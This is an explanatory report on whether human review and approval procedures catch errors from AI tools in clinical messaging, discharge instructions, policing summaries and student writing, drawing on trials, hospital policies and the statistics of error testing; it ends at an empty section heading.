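The older experiments mostly used software that classifies images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews reader studies, including a mammography experiment, in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made incorrect suggestions or missed a cancer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice raised their chance of a right decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold), and incorrect advice left them less accurate than they were without AI. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong outputs more often than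 others did.

Training doesn't reliably solve this. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a language model's incorrect advice. Explanations may not help either, because a fluent rationale can increase people's trust in a wrong answer.

A Spanish trial from September 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes better than most. Thirteen family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately hard cases. A computer randomly decided whether the physician would see an AI assistant's suggestions during each consultation. The assistant also ran in the background when the physician couldn't see it, so the researchers knew what it would have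 suggested.

When the AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it submitted a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who couldn't see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so many of these mistakes would have happened without the AI. The AI accounts for at most the difference of 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant with so few physicians (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The data fit anything from no effect to a very large one.

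Overall, the physicians did better with the assistant. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, though assisted consultations took 10.7% longer. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant, and the unassisted physicians weren't allowed to look anything up, which favored the assistant. Even so, the trial is useful evidence that a tool can mislead its users in some cases and still make them more accurate on average.

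Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases, which are tidier than the information doctors get from real patients. Still, the result contradicts the assumption behind many review mandates that adding a person can only make the result safer. A hospital that records only the AI errors its staff corrected will miss the cases where they rejected good advice.

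### The work of editing

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to fix the draft, which can take as long as the AI saved. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated the amount of editing needed by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. The team, mostly computer scientists at Dartmouth College, used 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff at a rural health system. An AI model trained for this task judged which parts of each draft matched the clinician's reply, and it agreed with expert human annotators 96% of the time.

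The best AI drafts would cut clinicians' edits by 25–26%, according to the researchers. A colleague's reply, used as a draft, would cut them by 24%. Clinicians evidently differ a lot in what they want to tell a patient, so even a faultless draft would need editing.

The 26% is an average of two measures, precision and recall, not a quarter of the clinician's time. Precision, $P$, is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. Recall, $R$, is the share of the desired reply that the draft already contains. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the commercial models tested, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43.

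Suppose the clinician wants to send ten sentences. The draft contains about four of them, but it runs to about 21 sentences, so the clinician must delete 17 and write six. Compared with starting from a blank page, the clinician avoids writing $10R$ sentences and has to delete $10R(1-P)/P$. The draft therefore saves time only if

$$\frac{\text{time to read and delete a sentence}}{\text{time to write one}} < \frac{P}{1-P} = 0.25.$$

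This draft might well save time for a slow typist but lose time for a fast one. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the time spent reading the sentences worth keeping.

Studies of live use point to small time savings at best. In one trial that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians took as long as before to read and answer messages, although they reported less exhaustion. In another, physicians with AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their answers were longer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that editing may take longer than writing, but the researchers have not yet measured editing time. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content.

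In live use, clinicians often ignore AI drafts. Across the trials that Hu and colleagues review, they typically used between 12% and 20% of drafts, and in one trial only 2.6% went out with little or no editing. These clinicians were much more sceptical than the participants in Biro and colleagues' simulation. Discarding a draft is an effective form of review, though it may not suit a hospital that bought the tool to save time.

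Dartmouth's comparison also shows that reviewers should look for drafts that offer an assessment when they should ask about symptoms. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and offered a medical assessment in 34%. Models given minimal instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of replies and offered an assessment in 89%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply explaining that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. The physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

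That draft could be dangerous even if every statement in it were true, because it leaves out a question it should have asked. Someone who checks it line by line for wrong statements will pass it. The reply to the parent of the child with ketoacidosis had the same defect.

### Is review incoherent?

The broadest objection to review mandates comes from policing. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) accepts that a person can supervise a narrow AI tool, such as one that produces a risk score. The tool does one task with a known accuracy, and the officer adds context that the tool lacks. The officer only has to decide whether the score makes sense in the circumstances, without checking how the tool produced it.

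Relins and Birks argue that this division of labour fails when a general-purpose model writes the analysis itself. To find a mistake in an AI-written intelligence summary, an officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. In the first case the officer didn't need the summary, and in the second the officer has repeated the work the AI was meant to take over. They conclude that for many such tasks it is incoherent to promise both the time savings of automation and the safety of human judgement, because gaining more of one means giving up some of the other.

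Fluent prose makes the officer's job harder. When a colleague's report is muddled, the thinking behind it may be too, but a language model can write a wrong conclusion as fluently as a right one. It can also give a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached the answer.

The argument depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Let $t_w$ be the time to do the work unaided, $t_c$ the time to check the AI's version, and $f$ the share of outputs the reviewer has to redo. AI with review saves time if

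$$t_c + f\,t_w < t_w.$$

Relins and Birks in effect claim that $t_c$ is about as large as $t_w$, in which case the inequality can't hold. They are right for some tasks. Suppose that summarising a 200-page case file takes 70 minutes, including 60 minutes of reading. A reviewer who wants to know what the AI left out must also read for 60 minutes. If one summary in five then has to be redone, review and rework take 74 minutes on average, compared with 70 minutes without AI.

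Checking AI output saves much more time in other tasks. A doctor who has just seen a patient might write the note in six minutes or check an AI-written one in two. Even if the doctor has to redo one AI-written note in five, the average is 3.2 minutes. The doctor already knows what the note should say, but the AI saves the typing. Relins and Birks treat knowing the analysis and writing it down as one job, but they are separate in much clinical and school paperwork.

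The same document can be easy for one person to check and hard for another. An officer who interviewed a witness can quickly check an AI summary of the interview. A supervisor who reads the summary a week later, to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern, can't check it without going back to the recording. The difficulty also depends on the document. A maths teacher can work through an AI-written exercise sheet in a few minutes, but can't check an AI summary of what 150 students wrote without reading all the originals.

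### Where review has worked

Breast screening has the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by the standard method of two readings. The AI-supported radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The trial shows that the earlier mammography experiments, in which AI gave wrong advice, were a poor guide to how AI would perform in a real screening programme. Its results are consistent with the view of Relins and Birks, who concede that oversight can work for narrow tools.

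Evidence on generated text is thinner. Hu and colleagues describe a small study in which retina specialists answered 21 patient questions on their own or by editing a draft from GPT-4. The edited answers scored higher for quality than those from the specialists alone or the AI models alone, and the specialists, who timed themselves, reported that editing was faster than writing. Relins and Birks consider this combination of speed and judgement incoherent. However, the specialists were checking short answers in their own field, which is close to the best case for a reviewer.

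In a much larger trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors simply copy the AI. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, and consultations with a report were 28.7% shorter than those without one.

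If the specialists had been copying, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on the others. A statistical classifier told the two sets apart barely better than chance. The notes also showed no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment.

This result is encouraging, but the study tested whether specialists copied the chatbot, not whether they caught its errors. The researchers didn't insert wrong reports to see who would notice. The specialists' notes disagreed with the chatbot's reports in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the subject. In most of the other cases without agreement, the specialist had left that part of the note blank. If the chatbot was usually right, specialists would have written much the same thing whether they copied it or thought for themselves.

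Unlike Biro's physicians, the specialists also had the patient in the room and could ask a question if the report looked odd. This access to independent evidence took almost no extra effort, and it probably explains more of the result than any special alertness on their part. A hospital should therefore expect review to work better for a note that the same clinician writes after an appointment than for a reply to a stranger's message.

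### As the tools improve

A large enough improvement in a tool can reduce harm even if staff stop paying attention, provided that the remaining errors are no more dangerous. In the earlier example, reviewers let through 33 errors in 1,000 messages from a tool with a 5% error rate. A tool with an error rate below 3.3% would leave fewer errors even with no review.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as a tool improves, even if they stay as alert as ever. Suppose the weaker tool's drafts contain 40 errors that are fairly easy to spot and ten that are subtle, and reviewers miss 25 of the easy ones and eight of the subtle ones. Those are the 33 missed errors out of 50 in the first case. If the next version eliminates the easy errors and keeps the subtle ones, reviewers miss eight out of ten, which is the 80% of the second case. A manager who saw the miss rate climb from two-thirds to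 80% might mistake the change in the tool for a lapse in attention and order more training.

Reviewers' actual attention probably declines too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect AI oversight with what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people supervising AI agents approve one request after another and gradually stop reading them. Much of their evidence concerns programmers, but a nurse who has approved 400 correct drafts in a row is in a similar position when the next one is wrong.

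There is some direct evidence of lost skill, though not from writing. Sánchez reviews a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When they worked without the AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before its introduction. This was a single before-and-after study, and the patients or workload may also have changed. Randomised trials also show that doctors find more adenomas while using AI, with detection rates of 54.8% compared with 40.4% in one trial. A clinic could therefore be better off overall even if its doctors became less able to notice what the AI missed, the ability that a review mandate relies on.

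No one knows whether reviewing AI-written messages erodes clinical judgement in the same way. The risk is probably greatest for people who never acquired the skill. An experienced physician who edits drafts for five years may lose some skill, but a trainee who has only ever edited drafts has no earlier skill to recover. Schools face a similar risk with new teachers, who may check AI-written lesson plans before they have learned to write their own.

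Institutions could also respond to a better tool by using it more. At eight errors per 1,000 messages, a hospital that uses it for four or five times as many messages will let through about as many errors as it did with the old tool, or more.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and building pauses into the software at important points. They also note that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. A clinic could easily address this by having the nurse read the patient's message and choose a next step before the draft appears. This would have helped most with the missing question about pregnancy, and it would keep the nurse in practice.

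Giving every draft the same minute of attention also makes little sense when only one review in 500 finds an error. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 messages describe new symptoms, and these contain eight of the ten errors. A hospital that reviewed only those 200 could spend five minutes on each in the same total time. But it would have to know that the errors cluster there, and the other two errors would still go out unread.

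The most direct way for a hospital to test whether review works is to add drafts with known errors to the queue and have the software stop them before they reach a patient. If staff missed 33 of 50 such drafts, the hospital could estimate the true miss rate at roughly 53% to 79%, and a larger test could show which kinds of error they miss most. Inserting twenty errors per 1,000 messages would also triple the number that reviewers of the better tool encounter, which gives them some of the practice they lost when the tool improved. The inserted errors would have to resemble the ones the current version makes, so somebody has to study how each new version fails before its drafts reach the reviewers.

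## Approval before use: risk tiers, tool lists and local testing

A reviewer can catch an AI tool's errors only after the institution has started using it. Approval happens earlier, when somebody decides whether staff may use the tool, for which tasks and under which conditions. Many institutions record these decisions in an approved-tool list, which names the tools they have reviewed and allowed, and the approved uses of each.

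Software that drafts discharge instructions is a useful case for comparing approval procedures because patients follow the instructions at home, where no nurse will notice a wrong dose. Such software is also common. In 2025, 34% of American hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

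### A discharge tool at UW Medicine

Suppose a ward at UW Medicine wants software that reads a patient's chart and drafts instructions for a nurse to edit. UW Medicine's policy, COMP.308, requires an internal review if the proposed use has any of 13 listed signs of possible elevated risk, unless the approved-tool list already covers it.

| Sign of possible elevated risk | Does the discharge tool have it? |
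|---|---|
| Patients see the output | Yes |
| Directly affects the electronic health record | Yes, if the instructions go into the record |
| Has access to identifiable patient data | Yes |
| Could expose de-identified data that nobody has certified | Depends on the vendor |
| Has access to other sensitive data, including personal details | Yes, through the chart |
| Affects clinical care, with or without human validation | Yes, since patients act on the instructions |
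| Affects billing or coding | No |
| Changes the work of unionised staff or trainees | Probably, if nurses or residents now write the instructions |
| Costs more than $100,000, once or annually | Depends on the price and the staff time |
| Comes from a new vendor | Not if the records company supplies it |
| Error rate is above current standard practice, or unknown | Yes, until somebody measures it |
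| Affects equity or accessibility | Probably, for patients who read little English |
| Has 2,000 or more users | Depends on how many wards adopt it |

The ward starts by submitting a project request to the IT department. UW Medicine added AI questions to its existing intake process instead of building a separate one. In the initial review, staff identify the risks and may approve the tool if suitable controls reduce them. For this tool, they might require a nurse to sign every draft and limit its use to adult wards. The compliance and information security teams also assess privacy and security risks.

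A secondary review can follow if the first reviewers can't put adequate controls in place, or if the tool has certain of the 13 signs. COMP.308 doesn't specify which, so the ward can't tell from the policy whether its request will need one review or two.

Staff may use the autocomplete in Microsoft Office, generate a picture for a slide, or have Microsoft's Copilot draft a meeting agenda without review. They may also use any tool on the approved list within its listed scope. If the list allowed the discharge tool on adult surgical wards, a second adult surgical ward could adopt it at once, but a children's ward would have to apply.

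An AI tool for discharge summaries often arrives as a new feature in software the hospital already owns. Richwine and colleagues found that 67% of hospitals using AI for discharge summaries get it solely from the company that supplies their electronic records. A purchasing rule could easily miss such a feature, because the hospital buys nothing new. UK ADVANCE's *2025 Guidelines and Recommendations for Generative AI in Clinical Care* (2024) requires the University of Kentucky health system's IT governance authorities to approve any generative AI inside the records system. A feature's appearance on the vendor's published roadmap doesn't count as approval.

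### Ignorance as a reason for review

The clause on error rates is unusual because it treats a lack of evidence as a risk. If only a high measured error rate led to review, a vendor could avoid review by not measuring.

UW Medicine counts an error rate as known only if the university or a neutral third party has assessed it, so a vendor's brochure claiming 99% accuracy is not enough. Valley Health System in New Jersey asks vendors to complete a detailed questionnaire about model design, bias, retraining and the risk of invented content, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. An internal task force then writes a risk assessment. The answers may reveal a good deal about the product, but without an independent test, the error rate would still be unknown under UW Medicine's rule.

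Read literally, the clause covers far too much. Probably nobody at the hospital has measured how often Copilot gets a meeting agenda wrong, yet the policy exempts that use. UW Medicine must therefore be considering how serious an error would be when it applies the clause. That is sensible, but it means staff can't apply the clause just by asking whether the error rate is known.

The clause also requires a comparison with current practice, but a ward may not know how often its nurses and doctors write faulty discharge instructions. Finding out would require checking a sample of old instructions against the charts.

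A bigger gap is that the clause requires a review but does not require anyone to measure the tool's error rate. Reviewers could approve the discharge tool because a nurse will check each draft, and list it without knowing how often it makes errors. Other staff could then use it within the listed scope without further review. UW Medicine could close this gap by first listing such tools for a limited trial in which staff count the errors.

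### Approving a use, a product or a tier

Mount Sinai evaluates and approves each intended use separately. If its AI Review Board approves the discharge tool, a doctor still can't use the same software to summarise charts for a nursing home. The rule makes sense because a tool makes different errors, at different rates, on different tasks. A model that writes clear advice for patients may leave out a detail that only another clinician would need.

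At Mount Sinai, the intended use also determines who decides whether to approve a tool. The AI Review Board handles patient care and billing, an executive committee handles hiring and other employment decisions, and department leaders handle most remaining uses. For a tool that uses sensitive information, the sponsor must make sure the appropriate staff have found it "effective for its intended use". This is more demanding than UW Medicine's requirement to control the risks, since a harmless tool can still be ineffective. But Mount Sinai doesn't define how much evidence is enough.

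In Richwine and colleagues' survey, hospitals with at least one AI use reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses listed. Under Mount Sinai's rule, a hospital with that many uses would need at least nine separate approvals, and more if departments chose different products.

New York City Public Schools uses a process called ERMA to review software products for students and staff, including what happens to their data. The district confirms that the vendor has signed an agreement on student information, explained what data it collects and how it protects that data, and met recognised security standards. The district says it wants the review to cover algorithmic bias, equity and instructional effectiveness as well.

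A district can check privacy largely from contracts and technical documents, but it has to test students to find out whether a maths tutor teaches maths. New York understandably built the privacy review first, especially since state law requires privacy protections. However, teachers who look up a tool on the district's portal may take "approved" to mean that the tool works. New York could reduce the confusion by listing what it has and has not reviewed for each product.

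KHI, the institute behind the Kansas hospital template, bases approval on the risk of the task. Tier A covers direct patient care, clinical decisions and any processing of patient data. Tier B covers operational work such as staff scheduling, and Tier C covers internal tasks such as checking the grammar of a non-sensitive document. The template also assigns each tool a security level from 1 to 3, with Level 1 the most secure. Tier A tasks require a Level 1 tool, Tier B tasks can use Level 1 or 2 tools, and Tier C tasks can use any of the three.

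The discharge tool is in Tier A. The department that wants it must submit a written request with evidence of clinical validation, then get approval from clinical, security and compliance staff and a final authority. If a Tier C tool starts handling patient data, the hospital must move it to the higher tier and meet all of that tier's requirements before anyone uses it again.

Level 1 mostly describes data protection, including encryption, multi-factor login and a privacy agreement. A tool can meet these conditions and still be inaccurate, so its accuracy has to be judged mainly from the validation evidence. The template doesn't specify how many cases that evidence should include.

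| Source | What reviewers approve | What they need to know about accuracy | Effect of an unknown error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW Medicine | A proposed use with any of 13 signs of risk | No set test | Triggers review |
| Mount Sinai | Each intended use | That the tool is effective for that use | None stated, but the sponsor must show effectiveness |
| New York City Public Schools | Each software product | Nothing yet | None |
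| KHI | Each tool, at a tier set by the task | Clinical validation evidence in Tier A | Doesn't change the tier |

### What the Joint Commission asks of hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published national guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, bias and training.

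Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, how it evaluated bias, and whether it will validate or adjust the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI give the example of a tool developed mainly on data from younger, healthy people, which may work less well for older patients. A hospital with many elderly patients could therefore test the discharge tool on charts with ten or more medicines.

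The guidance sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate. This is defensible in a document that covers everything from scheduling to diagnosis, but one hospital could test 20 drafts and another 2,000, and both would be following it.

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, and periodic ones for tools that "simply help" with administration or documentation. This leaves some doubt about how closely to monitor the discharge tool. A hospital could classify discharge instructions as documentation, although an error in them could lead a patient to take the wrong tablets. Under the Kansas template, the tool belongs in the highest tier because it uses patient data, however the hospital classifies it.

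In 2026 CHAI released playbooks with more detailed controls, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The certification assesses a hospital's governance, monitoring and training, not individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian Health, which had been refining its AI governance for years, was the first health system to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*).

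A certificate is therefore evidence that a hospital has a process for testing tools, but it doesn't show that the discharge software works. As of April 2026, the Joint Commission also had not made following the guidance a requirement for accreditation, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026).

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the hospital runs the discharge tool on $n$ past cases and finds no serious errors. If the tool makes a serious error in a share $p$ of drafts, and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

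$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 drafts without an error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, 300 error-free drafts in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean drafts | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Checking time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2.5 hours |
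| 300 | About 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a tool with an error rate of 0.5% would pass the 300-draft test about 22% of the time. In a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, that tool would produce about 100 faulty drafts annually.

Most local tests are too small to catch rare errors. If the tool makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 drafts, a test of 300 drafts has a 3% chance of including one. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 drafts without such a mistake, and checking them would take more than a year of full-time work. A small hospital that discharges three patients a day would need 27 years to collect that many cases.

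Requiring a perfect score can also lead a hospital to reject a good tool. Suppose clinicians make serious errors in 2% of discharge instructions and the tool makes them in 1%. If the hospital checked 150 drafts and found no serious errors, it could be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below 2%, but the tool would pass this test only 22% of the time. If the hospital instead checked 1,000 drafts and accepted up to 12 errors, a pass would still give it 95% confidence, and the tool would pass about 79% of the time.

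All these figures assume that the checkers notice every error. If they miss a share $m$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-m)}.$$

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages. If a hospital's reviewers missed errors at the same rate, 300 drafts in which they found no errors would show only that the error rate is below about 3%. The hospital could improve on this by having two people check each draft separately against the chart.

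### Clustered failures and new versions

A low bound on the overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group of patients. If 2% of the hospital's discharges are children, a random sample of 300 will include about six. Even if all six drafts are free of errors, the error rate for children could be as high as 39% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so small a sample). The overall bound remains correct for this mix of patients, but a children's ward could not use it to decide whether to adopt the tool. To bound the rate for children near 1%, the hospital would have to test about 300 children's drafts.

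Failures can also cluster because the test cases resemble each other. Suppose the hospital generates ten drafts from each of 30 patients' charts. If the tool misreads a chart once, it may well misread it every time. The correction used for classmates in New York's pilots, $1+(m-1)\rho$, applies here too. Now $m$ is the number of drafts per patient. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the correction is 5.5, and the 300 drafts count as only about 55 independent ones. The bound rises from 1% to more than 5%.

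Testing a tool on convenient users creates a similar problem. WakeMed, a health system in North Carolina, begins with small pilots among "engaged clinicians", its chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review. These clinicians may give the AI clearer notes than their busier colleagues do. Starting with them is cautious, but the pilot's error rate may not hold for the rest of the hospital.

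Even a well-designed test applies only to the version and settings the hospital tested. If the vendor replaces the model the next day, the 300 clean drafts came from a product the hospital no longer uses. The hospital can quickly run the saved charts through the new version, but someone still has to spend 25 hours checking the results.

The hospital also has to find out that the model has changed. KHI's sample contract requires vendors to report material changes to their AI systems before making them, and Mount Sinai's policy calls for a new evaluation if a tool changes materially. Both depend on the word "material", and a vendor could easily regard a new model as routine maintenance, so a hospital would do better to name model replacements explicitly in the contract.

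### How many hospitals test

The best national figures cover predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey with a 51% response rate. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, including 71% that had evaluated most or all of them. Another 15% didn't know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

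| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% |

In these figures, the gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals is 35 percentage points, compared with nine between large and small hospitals. The wording of the question may partly explain the larger gap, because it counted tests on data from the "hospital or health system". A rural hospital could truthfully answer yes if its parent company had tested the model on data from patients in a distant city.

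None of these figures shows how many cases a hospital checked, so a test on 20 patients counts the same as a test on 20,000. Generative AI is also harder to test than a sepsis warning, because a hospital can compare the warning with what happened to the patient, but someone has to read each set of generated discharge instructions.

Some hospitals adopted generative AI even though they did not routinely test AI models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, asked hospitals with predictive AI whether they tested most of their models for accuracy, tested most for bias and monitored most after deployment. Their percentages imply that about 23% of the hospitals in this group that were already using generative AI in 2024 did none of the three. The share of hospitals with generative AI in their records system rose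 from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and 77% used it either inside or outside that system.

Small hospitals often rely on vendors' claims about their tools. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* says an independent bias audit may be beyond these hospitals' expertise and resources, and calls the Joint Commission's recommendations aspirational for many of them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, also lists a shortage of staff trained in AI, high turnover and unwillingness to supervise tools continually as obstacles. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that 18% of health systems have mature AI programmes. These systems tend to be large, but only half said they had enough resources to implement the tools.

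Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, that the organization's certification can work for small rural providers as well as major health systems. KHI's template lets one person hold several governance roles, which makes it easier for small hospitals to use. This is realistic, but if the same manager signs for security, compliance and final approval, the extra signatures add little scrutiny. The template's request for vendor evidence from rural and low-volume hospitals is more useful, because it gives a small hospital a specific question to ask before it pays.

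Small hospitals could also share the testing. If ten of them each checked 30 drafts from the same version of the discharge tool and found no errors, their 300 clean cases would give a bound near 1%, compared with about 10% for each hospital alone. The shared figure is an average across the group, so it would be most informative if the hospitals had similar patients and used the same settings. A state hospital association could organise this without asking any member to hire a statistician.

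### Delay and unapproved tools

Critics object that approval procedures are slow and that staff will use whatever is on their phones while they wait. A nurse who can't get the discharge tool may paste the chart into a public chatbot, which is worse for privacy and probably no more accurate. Delay also makes the evidence less useful. If a vendor replaces its model every six months and a review takes four, the hospital can use each approved version for at most two months before the next one replaces it.

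Some indirect evidence suggests that hospitals that evaluate AI more thoroughly adopt generative AI more slowly. Among hospitals with predictive AI, Everson and colleagues found that 61% of those that consistently used one of three evaluation practices already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 40% of those that consistently used all three. Another 18% of the first group and 40% of the second planned to adopt it within a year. Current and planned use total about 80% in both groups, so thorough testing may delay adoption without preventing it.

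Even that may overstate the effect of testing. For-profit hospitals were unusually likely to test their predictive models, and only 6.5% of them used generative AI in 2024, though 51% planned to within a year. A few large companies could have produced much of the pattern by each making one decision for all their hospitals. Hospitals with none of the three evaluation practices were the least likely to use generative AI, at 28%, which is hard to explain if testing holds hospitals back.

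Approval procedures also spread while hospitals were adopting AI fastest. In the survey reported by Fierce Healthcare, 70% of health systems had some AI governance process in 2025, up from 41% a year earlier. These figures come from finance chiefs and don't show how long anyone waited for approval, but approval hasn't stopped hospitals in general from adopting AI.

Hospitals can shorten the wait for approval by reserving full review for uses that could do serious harm. UW Medicine's exemptions and the Kansas template's Tier C spare routine office work from full review. Mount Sinai lets employees use a public AI tool with a supervisor's permission if they enter no sensitive information, so a simple request could take minutes. The Kansas template also makes bypassing review a disciplinary offence, which may deter some staff but doesn't shorten the wait.

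None of these exemptions helps the ward that wants the discharge tool, since it can't use the tool without patient data. The hospital could complete the privacy review first and then allow a one-month trial in which two nurses check every draft against the chart. A ward with ten discharges a day would produce about 300 drafts. If the nurses found no serious errors, the hospital would have an upper bound of about 1% on the serious error rate for that ward's patients, along with a record of any smaller mistakes. The ward would get the tool within weeks, and the hospital could add an error rate to its approved-tool list.

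## Checking compliance: AI detectors and supervised assessment

A hospital can refuse to install an unapproved tool, but a university doesn't control the laptop on which a student writes an essay. Student declarations depend on honesty, so universities have looked for ways to check. Some use software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Others rely on secure assessment, meaning exams, oral tests or practical tests that staff supervise so they can control AI use.

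### What a detector reports

A text detector is a statistical model trained on examples of human and AI writing. It scores a new text by how closely the wording resembles each kind, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Turnitin, whose software universities also use to find plagiarism, shows instructors the percentage of a submission's long-form prose that its model judges to be AI-generated, according to its *AI Writing Detection*. A score of 40% doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that the student cheated. False positives are more common at low scores, so the software shows an asterisk in place of any score below 20%.

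A plagiarism match gives the panel a second document to compare with the essay. If the essay shares three paragraphs with a published article, the student and the panel can read the two side by side and argue about whether the student should have cited the article. An AI flag provides no document for comparison, and nobody can confirm it by rereading the essay. The student can produce old drafts or explain the argument aloud, but the panel could have asked for either without a detector.

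Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor that staff may spend a lot of time trying to prove AI use, while evidence of plagiarism is easier to collect. The University of Liverpool's *guidance for using ai detection tool in turnitin* calls the detector less reliable than the software that finds matching text. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* explains that students cannot see the detector's percentage or highlighted passages because of system constraints.

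### How many flags are wrong

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, 100 of them break the AI rule, and the detector catches 80 of those 100. If it flags 1% of honest work, it flags nine of the 900 honest students, and about 10% of its 89 flags are wrong. If it flags 5%, it flags 45 honest students, and 36% of its 125 flags are wrong.

Let $b$ be the share of students who break the rule, $t$ the share of those whom the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest students it flags. Then

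$$\text{share of flags that are wrong}=\frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f+bt}.$$

A vendor can estimate $t$ and $f$, but the university doesn't know $b$, which varies by class. If only ten of the 1,000 students broke the rule, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch eight of them and flag about ten honest students. More than half of its flags would be wrong, so a flag is weaker evidence in classes where fewer students break the rule.

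Turnitin put its false-positive rate at under 1% for documents in which it found more than 20% AI writing, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). At a 1% rate, a student who writes 40 essays over a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once may well do so again. Fewer students would then face a false accusation, but some would face several, and a panel could easily mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

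### Current accuracy

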